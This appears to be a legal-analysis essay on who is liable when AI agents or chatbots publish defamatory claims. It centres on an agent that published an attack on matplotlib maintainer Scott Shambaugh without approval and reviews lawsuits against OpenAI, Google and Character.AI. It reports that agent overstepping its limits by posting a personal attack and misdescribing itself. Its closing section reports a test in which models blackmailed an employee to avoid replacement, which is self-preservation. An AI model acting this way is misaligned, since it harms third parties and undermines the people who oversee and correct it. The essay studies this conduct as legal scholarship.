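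If the agent's step was unauthorised but still a means to the person's goal, Yao treats it as collaborative planning and applies the contractor rule. For example, Yao compares Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, to a customer who orders a result. Yao would first blame whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without a spending cap or an approval step, although a user who had knowingly given it blanket authority to pay might share the blame.

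If no such chain exists, or the agent has adopted a new final aim, the step is drift, which Yao compares to an employee's frolic. Because the shared plan has ended, the user is no longer vicariously liable, and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing a system that could depart from the plan without checking. The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, one of the duties in the "Reasonable Agent" standard that Yao proposes for developers, but doesn't affect the classification.

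Yao treats the attack on Shambaugh as a mixed case. The delegation was collaborative and the personal attack was closer to drift, but publication again raised the question of collaboration because the agent took a legally significant step without confirmation. In Yao's view, the operator could still be liable, depending on how much autonomy they had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer might bear primary liability for a system that could publish harmful claims without review.

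However, the operator was also the deployer. They gave the agent its accounts and told it not to ask before responding, so some of the liability that Yao moves away from the user would return to them. The attack may also not count as drift, since the record arguably connects it to the operator's own aims.

### Why the comparison breaks down

The frolic rule depends on the employee having purposes of their own. It seems unfair to hold an employer liable when a driver takes the van to the seaside, because the driver is pursuing a private interest. An AI agent has no such private interest. If a court inferred a purpose from the agent's conduct, the most natural one would be getting its code accepted, which was the operator's project. The attack on Shambaugh looks less like the driver's trip than like a salesman slandering a competitor to win an order. The salesman is doing his job badly, and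 his employer will often be liable.

Yao could reply that the comparison concerns the structure of the plan and doesn't require the software to have motives. This reply is more convincing when the output has no connection to anything the user wanted. But in the companion-chatbot case the user is also the victim, so there is hardly any liability for the frolic rule to remove. A harder test would be an agent that is told to organise someone's photographs and instead accuses a neighbour of theft. Releasing the user from liability might well be right in that case, but a court could reach the same result by finding that the user neither intended the post nor carelessly allowed it.

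The rules on frolics and contractors also rest on the assumption that the victim can sue somebody other than the employer. The driver remains liable, and a contractor usually has a business and perhaps insurance. With an AI agent there is no such person to sue, so the loss would fall on the victim unless the law made someone else liable.

Yao proposes the developer instead, but the developer never took on the operator's job and may not know that the agent exists. A developer is more like the van's manufacturer than its driver. There may be good reasons in product liability law to hold a manufacturer liable, but the employer having avoided liability isn't one of them. In the matplotlib case, the operator also switched between models from several companies, so it might be hard even to identify the developer whose model wrote the post.

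Treating the user as a contractor's customer raises a further problem. Yao emphasises how little control the user exercised over the agent's methods, but the Restatement also counts a right to control that nobody used. The matplotlib operator could have rewritten the persona file, installed a hook that blocked posts, or stopped the agent at any time. Few employers have that much control over a human being. If courts looked only at the control a person used, people could reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. Yao's comparison is more convincing for someone who uses a closed commercial service and cannot change its permissions.

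Even if the comparison were perfect, it would give the operator only limited protection. An employee's frolic relieves the employer of vicarious liability, but not of liability for the employer's own carelessness, such as giving a van to a driver with a history of taking it on personal trips. Shambaugh could therefore still argue that the operator was careless to let the agent post without review.

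### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, borrow from agency law for nearly the opposite purpose. They regard AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people, so the law's task is to decide which people should bear the risk. In general, they argue, nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. A firm that would be liable for a libel by its press officer shouldn't escape liability by replacing the press officer with software.

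They describe several routes to liability. People who use a program may be liable, as principals are, for what it does on their behalf. Users may also be liable for employing a badly trained or poorly regulated program, much as an employer can be liable for failing to supervise staff. Those who design the program have duties like those of a product's designer, and those who host it for others must make it reasonably safe. More than one of these routes could apply to the same post.

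Ayres and Balkin would judge programs by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, because programs lack intentions. Where necessary, they would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They argue that the law makes liability depend on a speaker's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, since people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet even when what they would say is true. A program has no such fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

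This overlooks the person who runs the program. A journalist who uses an agent to publish summaries of court records might stop if any error could lead to liability, and readers would lose the accurate summaries along with the inaccurate ones. Ayres and Balkin consider readers' interests, but reply that the law doesn't protect a human who defames a public figure with actual malice just because people want to read the libel. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because the journalist may have had no malice.

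Objective standards do, however, solve a problem with comparing an AI agent to an employee. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and it is hard to say whether a program was careless. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable human blogger would have published the same claims about Shambaugh without checking them. If not, the agent's conduct fell below the standard, and the court could decide whether the operator is liable for it.

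It is less clear whether the operator would then be liable without having been careless. Treating the agent like a human employee suggests so, because an employer can be vicariously liable without being at fault. But for defamation, Ayres and Balkin recommend a negligence standard, under which designers must take reasonable precautions and users must take reasonable steps to verify what they publish. They mainly have in mind a person who prompts a model, reads the answer and decides whether to pass it on, whereas the matplotlib operator had left that decision to the agent.

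The stricter rule seems easier to justify for a business that replaces paid staff with software, since the business would otherwise avoid liability as well as wages. It is harder to justify for a hobbyist who would never have hired a blogger, so negligence is probably the better standard there. Telling an agent to publish often without asking first would be strong evidence of negligence.

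## Can there be fault when no person knew the statement was false?

An operator who was careless in letting an agent post can still deny being careless about whether the post was true. In the United States, a plaintiff usually has to prove fault about falsity as well as publication. Public figures must prove actual malice, and private individuals generally must prove negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* explains that the required fault also depends on the statement's subject. On a matter of public concern, a private person who proves negligence can recover for proven harm. On purely private matters, the Constitution may allow liability without fault, but almost every state requires negligence.

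These rules assume that somebody had, or should have had, a view about whether the statement was true. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a mayor took a bribe, her lawyers can ask what the reporter knew, whom he called and whether his editor had doubts. If a model writes the same sentence and an agent posts it, there may be nobody who believed it, doubted it or decided not to check it. Funk and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg Government, say that algorithms can't form the intent the law requires. They suggest that courts may look for recklessness in how a company designed, trained or deployed its model, or in its failure to correct errors after a complaint. With an agent, a court could also look at the decision to let it post without review. A court willing to go further might treat the model's own processing as part of what the company knew.

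English law largely avoids this problem because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone knew or should have known the statement was false. Instead, the defendant generally has to prove that it is true. But the claimant must show serious harm to reputation, which Inforrm expects to be difficult if a chatbot's answer reached only one reader and that reader didn't believe it.

### Carelessness in building the model

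That is roughly what happened in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the leading American decision on the evidence in an AI libel case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link, it replied that it couldn't access the internet. He tried twice more, and it produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found this suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

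Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for the company without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning at length. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as "actual facts". Walters also conceded that he suffered no actual damages. On negligence, he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would invent things. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable however much care it took, which is strict liability.

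The judge treated Walters as a public figure, so he also needed to prove actual malice. This requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl would probably be false, and a general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough.

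Walters v. OpenAI is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Walters never rebutted OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Eric Goldman's blog argues that the claim was too weak for the case to be much of a guide to others, and adds that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

A better-prepared plaintiff could identify a workable precaution that the company didn't take. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests several, such as removing quotation marks from output if most of the quotations are invented, or having the program recheck anything that looks like an accusation. When Eugene Volokh asked GPT-4 about law professors with criminal convictions, it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations,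 then withdrew the claim when he asked for details. If a second query can expose an error, the company could arguably run that query before showing anyone the answer. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech and self-harm, but Volokh found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation. The GPT-4 exchange is from 2023, and newer models may well behave differently, but plaintiffs can still use this method of proof.

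Volokh warns on The Volokh Conspiracy that juries might side with an injured individual against a large corporation and call even the best possible design unreasonable because it still produced some false statements. Companies might then abandon useful designs along with careless ones.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, claims much greater harm. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a case with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued the company. It blames Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, and says the sources cited in the summary did not support the claim. Wolf River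 sued Google in March 2025 and wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

No court has yet ruled on whether Google was at fault. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had applied too late to move it. Wolf River will need to prove only negligence if the state court treats it as a private figure. Jotwell notes that, under Volokh's approach, some private plaintiffs could win by proving negligence even if they had not first warned the AI company about the falsehood.

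### Ignoring a warning

A public figure who sues will usually need to show that the company was warned. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively proposes that an AI company may have actual malice if it receives notice of a particular falsehood in its program's output and refuses to act. On his blog, he gives the example of a man, R.R., who tells the company that its program keeps quoting nonexistent articles about him and reporting a federal prosecution that never happened. An employee can check both points with a search, and the company can then add a filter that compares new output with a table of known falsehoods and removes any match. If it does nothing and the program repeats the claims, someone at the company knows by then that they are false.

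Volokh compares the company to the newspaper in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989). The plaintiff had made available audiotapes that supported his side of the story, but nobody at the paper listened to them. The Supreme Court held that such "purposeful avoidance of the truth" could be actual malice. Volokh also answers the objection that no employee wrote the AI's words. He replies that bookshop employees don't write the books they sell either, but a bookshop can be liable once it learns that a book contains a particular libel.

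He would require a company to take only reasonable steps to filter out the statement, because a filter that caught every rewording would also block innocent sentences about the same person. A company that took those steps would avoid liability for knowing defamation. If a credible source made the accusation and the subject disputes it, he is inclined to think the company shouldn't have to investigate.

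The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is relying on this kind of notice. In December 2023, he complained to Google on X that its chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him, but later told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Starbuck complained again on X in February 2024 and sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements from the following two months, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and had shot a man in the leg.

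On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the claim in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that the complaint did not disclose what the letters said. She held that, under Delaware's rules, it was enough that the letters could have identified the same falsehoods and that the people responsible could have read them and done nothing. She distinguished *Walters* partly because Starbuck had warned the company and partly because the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence. The decision shows that a notice theory can survive a motion to dismiss in a state with a very low threshold. It doesn't establish that Google ignored a warning or that AI output can be defamatory, a point Google accepted only for its motion.

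Sergii Grybniak has also sued Google and X, over output saying that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. The court had ruled only that he failed to register a securities offering, and he settled the remaining claims without admitting fraud. He alleges that the output continued after he told the companies about the mistake. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), these suits brought the number of American lawsuits over libellous AI output to nine by June 2026. The Starbuck ruling appears to be the latest substantial decision on fault in any of them.

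Notice is much less useful against an agent's post than against a chatbot's answers. A chatbot may give the same false answer to thousands of people over many months, so a filter added after notice can still prevent most of the harm. The matplotlib agent wrote its attack once, and many of the developers whose opinion mattered to Scott Shambaugh had probably seen it before he could have told anyone what was false. A warning would still matter if the agent wrote a second post with the same falsehoods. But for damage done in the first few hours, a plaintiff has to show fault in something that happened before publication.

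### The chatbot's answers as evidence

Starbuck also cites output from Google's AI as evidence of actual malice. He alleges that the output included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wants a court to rely on the program's output about itself while rejecting everything it produced about him.

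The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence. She thought the program might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. She also inferred from the figure of 2.8 million users that people other than Starbuck had seen the statements.

The inference was permissible at that stage, but these answers are weak evidence. A language model asked about its own motives produces a plausible answer whether or not it has any record of how engineers built it. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, another of Gemini's replies mentioned its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. A series of pointed questions could easily prompt such a confession. The matplotlib agent's description of itself was also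 unreliable, since it claimed on GitHub to have deployed itself. Google's usage logs and internal emails would be far better evidence of who saw the statements and what its staff intended.

Even if the confession were accurate, it would be evidence only about what people did or knew. Judge Adams repeated the rule that a plaintiff suing an organisation must bring actual malice "home" to the individuals responsible for the publication. Starbuck's theory is that Google's engineers built the bias on purpose and that the program's confession is evidence of this. That theory does not rely on attributing the program's own knowledge to Google.

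The second possibility would arise more directly if an agent's log showed that, just before posting, the model produced the line "no source found for this claim". A court could use the line as evidence that a simple check would have caught the error, which would help to prove negligence. To find actual malice, however, the court would have to attribute the line to an operator who never opened the log. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge programs by objective standards might support that attribution, but the existing rule, which depends on a responsible person's state of mind, does not.

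### From an answer to a post

In these lawsuits, the false statements were answers to users or search summaries. The complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) describes users who "submit queries" about Starbuck and receive a false biography. Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit he had chosen, and only he received the answer. By contrast, nobody asked MJ Rathbun about Scott Shambaugh. The subject came from the agent's own output, and its commands made the post visible to the public and Shambaugh's fellow developers.

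This weakens some of the defences that work for chatbots. Riehl had received OpenAI's warnings, while a visitor to MJ Rathbun's blog had agreed to no terms of service. The visitor might work out that an AI had written the post, but that is weaker notice than a repeated warning that the text may be untrue. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* describes another likely defence, that a chatbot only drafts text and its user decides whether to publish it. When an agent posts its own draft, no user makes that decision.

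Lawsuits so far have mostly concerned how a company built and maintained a model for millions of people. An agent's operator is a different possible defendant, because the operator decided to connect the model to an account and let it post unread. A court can ask whether that decision was reasonable without attributing any thoughts to the software. Fuller (2026), in *Defamation by AI*, expects that even if AI companies keep winning, there could be many claims against people who republish what their models invent. AEI similarly thinks that a journalist who relied on ChatGPT's output without checking it would be at fault. An operator who neither reads nor checks the output is hardly in a better position.

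The human's role is now coming up in litigation. In *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, Satterfield (2026) reported in November on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests how the law treats AI-generated content. An agent's operator would face the question in the title.

### Was the matplotlib operator at fault?

Shambaugh would much prefer to sue as a private person. The Supreme Court has recognised that someone can be a public figure for a limited purpose, usually by stepping into a particular public controversy to influence its outcome. Walters, whose radio programme draws 1.2 million listeners in each quarter-hour, was a public figure for a story about a gun-rights group. Shambaugh helps maintain a very widely used library, but he had closed one request under an existing rule and considered doing so routine. His later blog posts made him better known, but in *Hutchinson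 v. Proxmire* (1979) the Court held that defendants can't turn someone into a public figure through the alleged libel itself. On these facts he was probably a private person, though a court might disagree if he had campaigned publicly for restrictions on AI code.

As a private person, Shambaugh would have to prove that the operator was negligent about the truth. The operator could cite *Walters* to argue that knowing a model makes mistakes isn't negligence. But OpenAI can't have an employee read every answer before a user sees it, whereas the operator had one blog with few posts. Unlike Walters, Shambaugh could also point to a specific precaution that the defendant had rejected. OpenClaw's default rules put public posts under "Ask first", but the operator told the agent to respond without asking. Bloomberg Government advises companies to have people review output on sensitive topics, partly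 because the companies can later cite the review as evidence of diligence.

Negligence seems likely, assuming the post contains a false statement that damaged Shambaugh. The post was a long attack on a named stranger, and a reasonable person would at least have asked where the claims came from before putting it online. The operator's best reply is that reading the draft would not have revealed which details were false, since someone who knew nothing of Shambaugh might have found the post rude and still believed it. That is a fair point about the details, but it is less persuasive about the post as a whole. The treatment of AI contributions to free software is arguably a matter of public concern, and if it is, Shambaugh would also have to prove actual harm. This could be difficult, since the agent's link drew a hostile reaction and some readers may have thought worse of the agent than of him.

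If a court treated Shambaugh as a limited public figure, his claim over the original post would probably fail. By their own account, the operator never saw the post and so had no doubts about it. Shambaugh could argue that "you respond, dont ask me" was purposeful avoidance of the truth, as in *Harte-Hanks*. But the newspaper in that case had reason to doubt a specific story and ignored tapes that might have settled whether it was true. The operator avoided reading anything at all, which is careless but different from suspecting that a claim about Shambaugh was false and choosing not to check. Judge Cason's approach also requires that the operator was aware the particular output was probably false.

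Rather perversely, an operator who reads nothing is safer than one who reads every draft, since an operator who posts a draft despite serious doubts about its truth can have actual malice. A newspaper owner who left everything to the staff was always safer too, but the plaintiff could still examine what the reporter believed. Once the operator has read the post and learned what is false in it, the usual rules apply again, and leaving it up could be evidence of actual malice.

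### Facts and opinions

A claim over the post could fail before a court considers anybody's fault, because a statement can be libellous only if a reader would take it as asserting a fact and evidence could prove it false. For example, calling a restaurant the worst in town is not libellous, but falsely saying its kitchen has rats could be. Starting with "I think" does not protect a factual accusation, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). But courts generally treat a harsh conclusion as opinion if the writer sets out the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge it for themselves.

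*Three Students' Libel Lawsuit over Columbia "Doxing Truck" Can Go Forward* (Volokh, 2026) describes a New York case from March 2026 that shows the limit of this protection. The group Accuracy in Media had labelled three students "Columbia's Leading Antisemites" on the basis of a letter by student groups about the attacks of 7 October 2023. People may argue indefinitely about who deserves such a label, but evidence can establish whether the students were involved in the letter. They say they were not, and the judge let their claim proceed.

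Most of the attack on Shambaugh, including the insults and guesses about his motives, is on the safer side of that line. The accusation of prejudice is a conclusion drawn from a real event, the closing of the request, and the agent had posted a link to the attack in the discussion of that request, where readers could see the exchange. The test is how a reasonable reader would understand the words, so it makes no difference that a program wrote them and nobody held the opinion.

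The agent's distorted version of the project's rule on AI code is closer to a misstatement of fact. It resembles Grybniak's complaint, in which the output exaggerated what a real document said. But many programmers would think no less of a maintainer who turned away AI agents. The remaining basis for a claim is the details that Shambaugh says the model made up. If one of them is false, concerns something he did, and would make other developers think less of him, he meets some of the requirements for a claim. A patient whose dentist's agent falsely accused her of not paying her bills would have a much stronger claim, because the practice's own records could prove the accusation false.

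## When are the makers of the model and the agent software liable?

A judgment against the matplotlib operator would be worth little to Scott Shambaugh if the operator stayed anonymous or had no money. He might then sue whoever made the model and the agent software. The model's developer influenced the words of the post, while the software maker decided whether the post could be published without a person reading it first. Anthropic made both the model and the test program in the Philadelphia case, but one can still distinguish a model that invents a sighting from a test program that lets the model submit it.

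American plaintiffs usually bring several claims against a product's maker at once. For negligent design, they must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Liability for a design defect is strict in principle, so it depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. In practice, many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, a feasible change that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, even if the design was sound.

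### What could each maker have done differently?

A developer could train its model never to write attacks on named people, but that would block a lot of legitimate work, such as drafting complaints about builders and critical reviews of politicians' records. A narrower restriction might apply only when the model has tools for posting and no person has asked for the text. The model often has enough information to apply this restriction, because the agent software puts instructions and a list of tools into the model's context. But the developer depends on what the software sends, which may not show whether anyone reads the posts before they go up. A plaintiff would also need evidence that such training works. Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done.

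The alternative design is easier to describe for the software maker. OpenClaw's "Ask first" rule is only text for the model to read. The program could instead hold every public post until a person approves it. Yao proposes a check of this kind before any act that affects outsiders or has legal consequences, and treats its absence in the matplotlib case as a design defect. Such a check is technically possible, since Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents for programmers, can already require a person's approval before they run certain commands or use the network. Yao notes that these products guard against technical risks and were not designed to catch a false statement about a stranger.

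A check on public posts would be harder to build than it sounds. The matplotlib agent published its attack by uploading files to GitHub with the same tool it used to offer code. A program that checked only for blog posts or tweets would have missed it, and one that required approval for every upload would have made the agent nearly useless. A compromise would be to require approval only when the files feed a public website.

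An alternative design helps the plaintiff only if it would have prevented this particular harm. The operator had told the agent not to ask, and might well have switched the check off on the first day. Suppose 90 out of 100 operators would keep the check on and read what it showed them. Software without the check would then be less safe for almost everyone an agent might write about, but Shambaugh would still lose on causation if the matplotlib operator was one of the other ten.

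Yao argues that the maker shouldn't be completely excused when a user switches off approval. A user who makes an informed choice to remove the check may bear more of the fault, but permission to send replies doesn't cover inventing accusations. Yao therefore says the software should request approval again before it makes one. This seems right as advice to designers, though it assumes the software can detect an accusation. It also doesn't fully solve the causation problem, since an operator who dislikes these requests may approve the second one without reading it. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to such requests and that nobody has yet tested whether they work as intended.

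### Would a warning have helped?

Warnings protected OpenAI in *Walters* because the person who read the false statement had also seen the warnings. When an agent posts, the operator sees any warnings but the public reads the statement, so a warning can protect the victim only by changing what the operator does.

A warning probably wouldn't have changed much here. Courts generally reject a failure-to-warn claim if the person who needed the warning already knew about the danger or would not have read it. Anyone who read OpenClaw's default rules could see that its makers thought an agent should ask before posting in public, and the operator chose not to require that. The claim would be stronger against a company that advertised its agent as safe to leave unsupervised.

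A maker could in theory warn the victim instead, but it rarely knows who that will be. In a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the matplotlib case, the model's developer had presumably never heard of Shambaugh before the agent wrote about him.

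### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability law developed around physical goods like cars and water heaters, so a plaintiff also has to persuade a court that software counts as a product. The most important American ruling on AI concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims.

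The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to sexual messages and remarks about suicide, which are expressions, but also to the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems and its characters' human mannerisms. The judge classed these last three as design choices and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them. She relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling that the taxi company Lyft's app was a product in a claim that it had distracted a driver.

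On this reasoning, a missing approval step looks like a missing age check, because a plaintiff can describe it without quoting the post. A complaint that a model writes false things about people is much closer to a complaint about expression. The software maker may therefore be more exposed to liability on this point than the model's developer, even though the model produced the words.

The order is also relevant to a developer that supplies a model for someone else's software. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. Under the rule the judge applied, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product and this made the product defective. The judge let the claim continue because Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology directly and provided computing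 services adapted to Character.AI's needs. She said it would not be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly.

Nothing suggests that any developer worked with the matplotlib operator in this way. The operator chose the models and connected them to OpenClaw, as any customer could. Shambaugh would therefore have to prove that the model itself was defective, which is difficult when the same model writes harmless text for millions of other people.

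No appeal court reviewed the order, so it remains one trial judge's view of what Garcia had alleged, and other courts are free to disagree. In a court filing on 7 January 2026, the parties reported a settlement that covered Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had raised the possibility that early wins like this one would give plaintiffs "false hope", and the settlement leaves that question unanswered.

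In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, but the court would not extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs did not have to settle what counts as a product to win on negligence, and someone suing over an agent's post could also try a negligence claim. The next rulings may come from San Francisco, where a judge has coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes these as traditional product claims applied to a new technology.

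### A damaged reputation is a different kind of harm

The plaintiffs in these lawsuits allege death, self-harm or mental illness. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, on which many states base strict product liability, covers "physical harm" to a person or their property. Courts have extended it to bystanders as well as buyers, so it would not matter that Shambaugh never used OpenClaw. But courts do not appear to have extended it to reputational harm.

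Courts also have a constitutional reason to be careful with product claims. Bloomberg Government expects plaintiffs to argue that a system is defective because it predictably generates harmful falsehoods. If that argument succeeded under strict liability, plaintiffs could recover for a false statement on a matter of public concern without proving fault, which defamation law does not allow. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court required a public figure to prove actual malice even though his claim was for emotional distress, not libel. A court would probably treat a product claim over an agent's post the same way, at least where the only injury is to reputation.

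Evidence of bad design could still support an ordinary defamation claim against a maker by helping to prove negligence. Publication would then be difficult to prove. Robby Starbuck's case against Google, which the judge called "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026), concerns answers that Google's own chatbot showed to users. A developer whose model runs inside someone else's agent only returns text to a program. In the matplotlib case, probably no person read that text until it appeared on the operator's blog. OpenClaw's makers were even further removed, because their program ran on a machine that the operator controlled and they never received the text.

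Shambaugh could reply that section 577 of the Restatement also covers negligent communication, and that the makers negligently communicated whatever the agent wrote by releasing it with the ability to post without approval. That would be a very broad reading of the section, because the makers supplied a general tool and another person decided to give it a blog.

### Free speech

Character.AI's main defence was that its chatbot's output was speech, which its users had a First Amendment right to receive. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She drew on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform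 lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory".

The criticism has some force, since people plainly read a chatbot's sentences as communicating ideas. Shambaugh's libel claim depends on readers having understood the agent's post as a statement of fact about him, so it would be awkward for him to argue that the post was not speech. He does not need that argument, because the First Amendment limits defamation claims by requiring proof of falsity and fault, and a plaintiff who proves both can win even though the post was speech.

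Free speech is a stronger objection to liability for what a model writes than to liability for omitting an approval step. The step would apply to any public post, whether it praised a maintainer or attacked him, and the operator could still publish either. Delay also burdens speech, as a maker might point out, but a few minutes' delay is a light burden for a blog about software.

### Europe's new directive

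The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a person's own device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Manufacturers are liable, even without fault, for products that lack the safety people are entitled to expect. When courts decide what safety people are entitled to expect, they must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer whose design allows a product to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm, much as California bars the autonomy defence.

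The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If the technology's complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is probable, the court must presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability by pointing to a third party who contributed to the damage, which would matter a great deal if the third party was an anonymous operator.

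These rules will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". The rules will not cover the software behind the attack on Shambaugh, which reached the market earlier, though a later version might qualify as a new product if an update changed it substantially.

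Even after that date, most victims of an agent's libel will get nothing from the directive. Article 6 allows compensation for "only" these types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the claimant does not use for professional purposes.

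Damage to reputation is not on the directive's list of harms that trigger liability. The preamble gives privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss as examples of harm that does not trigger liability by itself, and reputational damage seems to belong with them. Companies cannot claim at all, so a business in the position of Wolf River Electric, the solar contractor suing Google in Minnesota, would have no case under the directive.

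If an agent's false accusation caused someone a medically recognised illness, such as depression, they might be able to claim for the illness and for the financial losses that followed from it. They would still have to show that a defect in the software caused the illness. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so a manufacturer would argue that the text caused the harm, not the software. The claimant's best answer would be to draw a distinction like Judge Conway's in Florida and argue that the missing approval step was the defect.

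Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it "outside the course of a commercial activity". Putting code in a public repository is not in itself commercial, but charging for the software is, and supplying it in exchange for personal data usually is too. Whether OpenClaw's makers could rely on the exemption would depend on how they supplied the software. If a company builds free software written by volunteers into a commercial agent, the company is liable for defects in that software and the volunteers remain exempt.

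A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to someone like Shambaugh. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law compensates, and in some circumstances courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims must therefore use national law, which the product directive leaves in place. The German rulings against Google and xAI suggest that claims under national law can succeed against a company that displays the statement itself.

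### What could the makers foresee?

Negligence depends on what a reasonable maker would have expected. By February 2026, developers had published evidence that models might act against a person who stood in their way. In a 2025 test, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 work as an assistant at an invented company. According to Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer*, the model received emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the employee responsible was having an affair. In 96 per cent of runs, it threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement.

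Anthropic then gave other companies' models the same scenarios and let them send messages without human approval. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail in 95 per cent of tests and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The matplotlib agent likewise looked for information about a person who was in its way and used it to pressure him. A plaintiff could fairly argue that any large developer had been on notice of this kind of behaviour for months.

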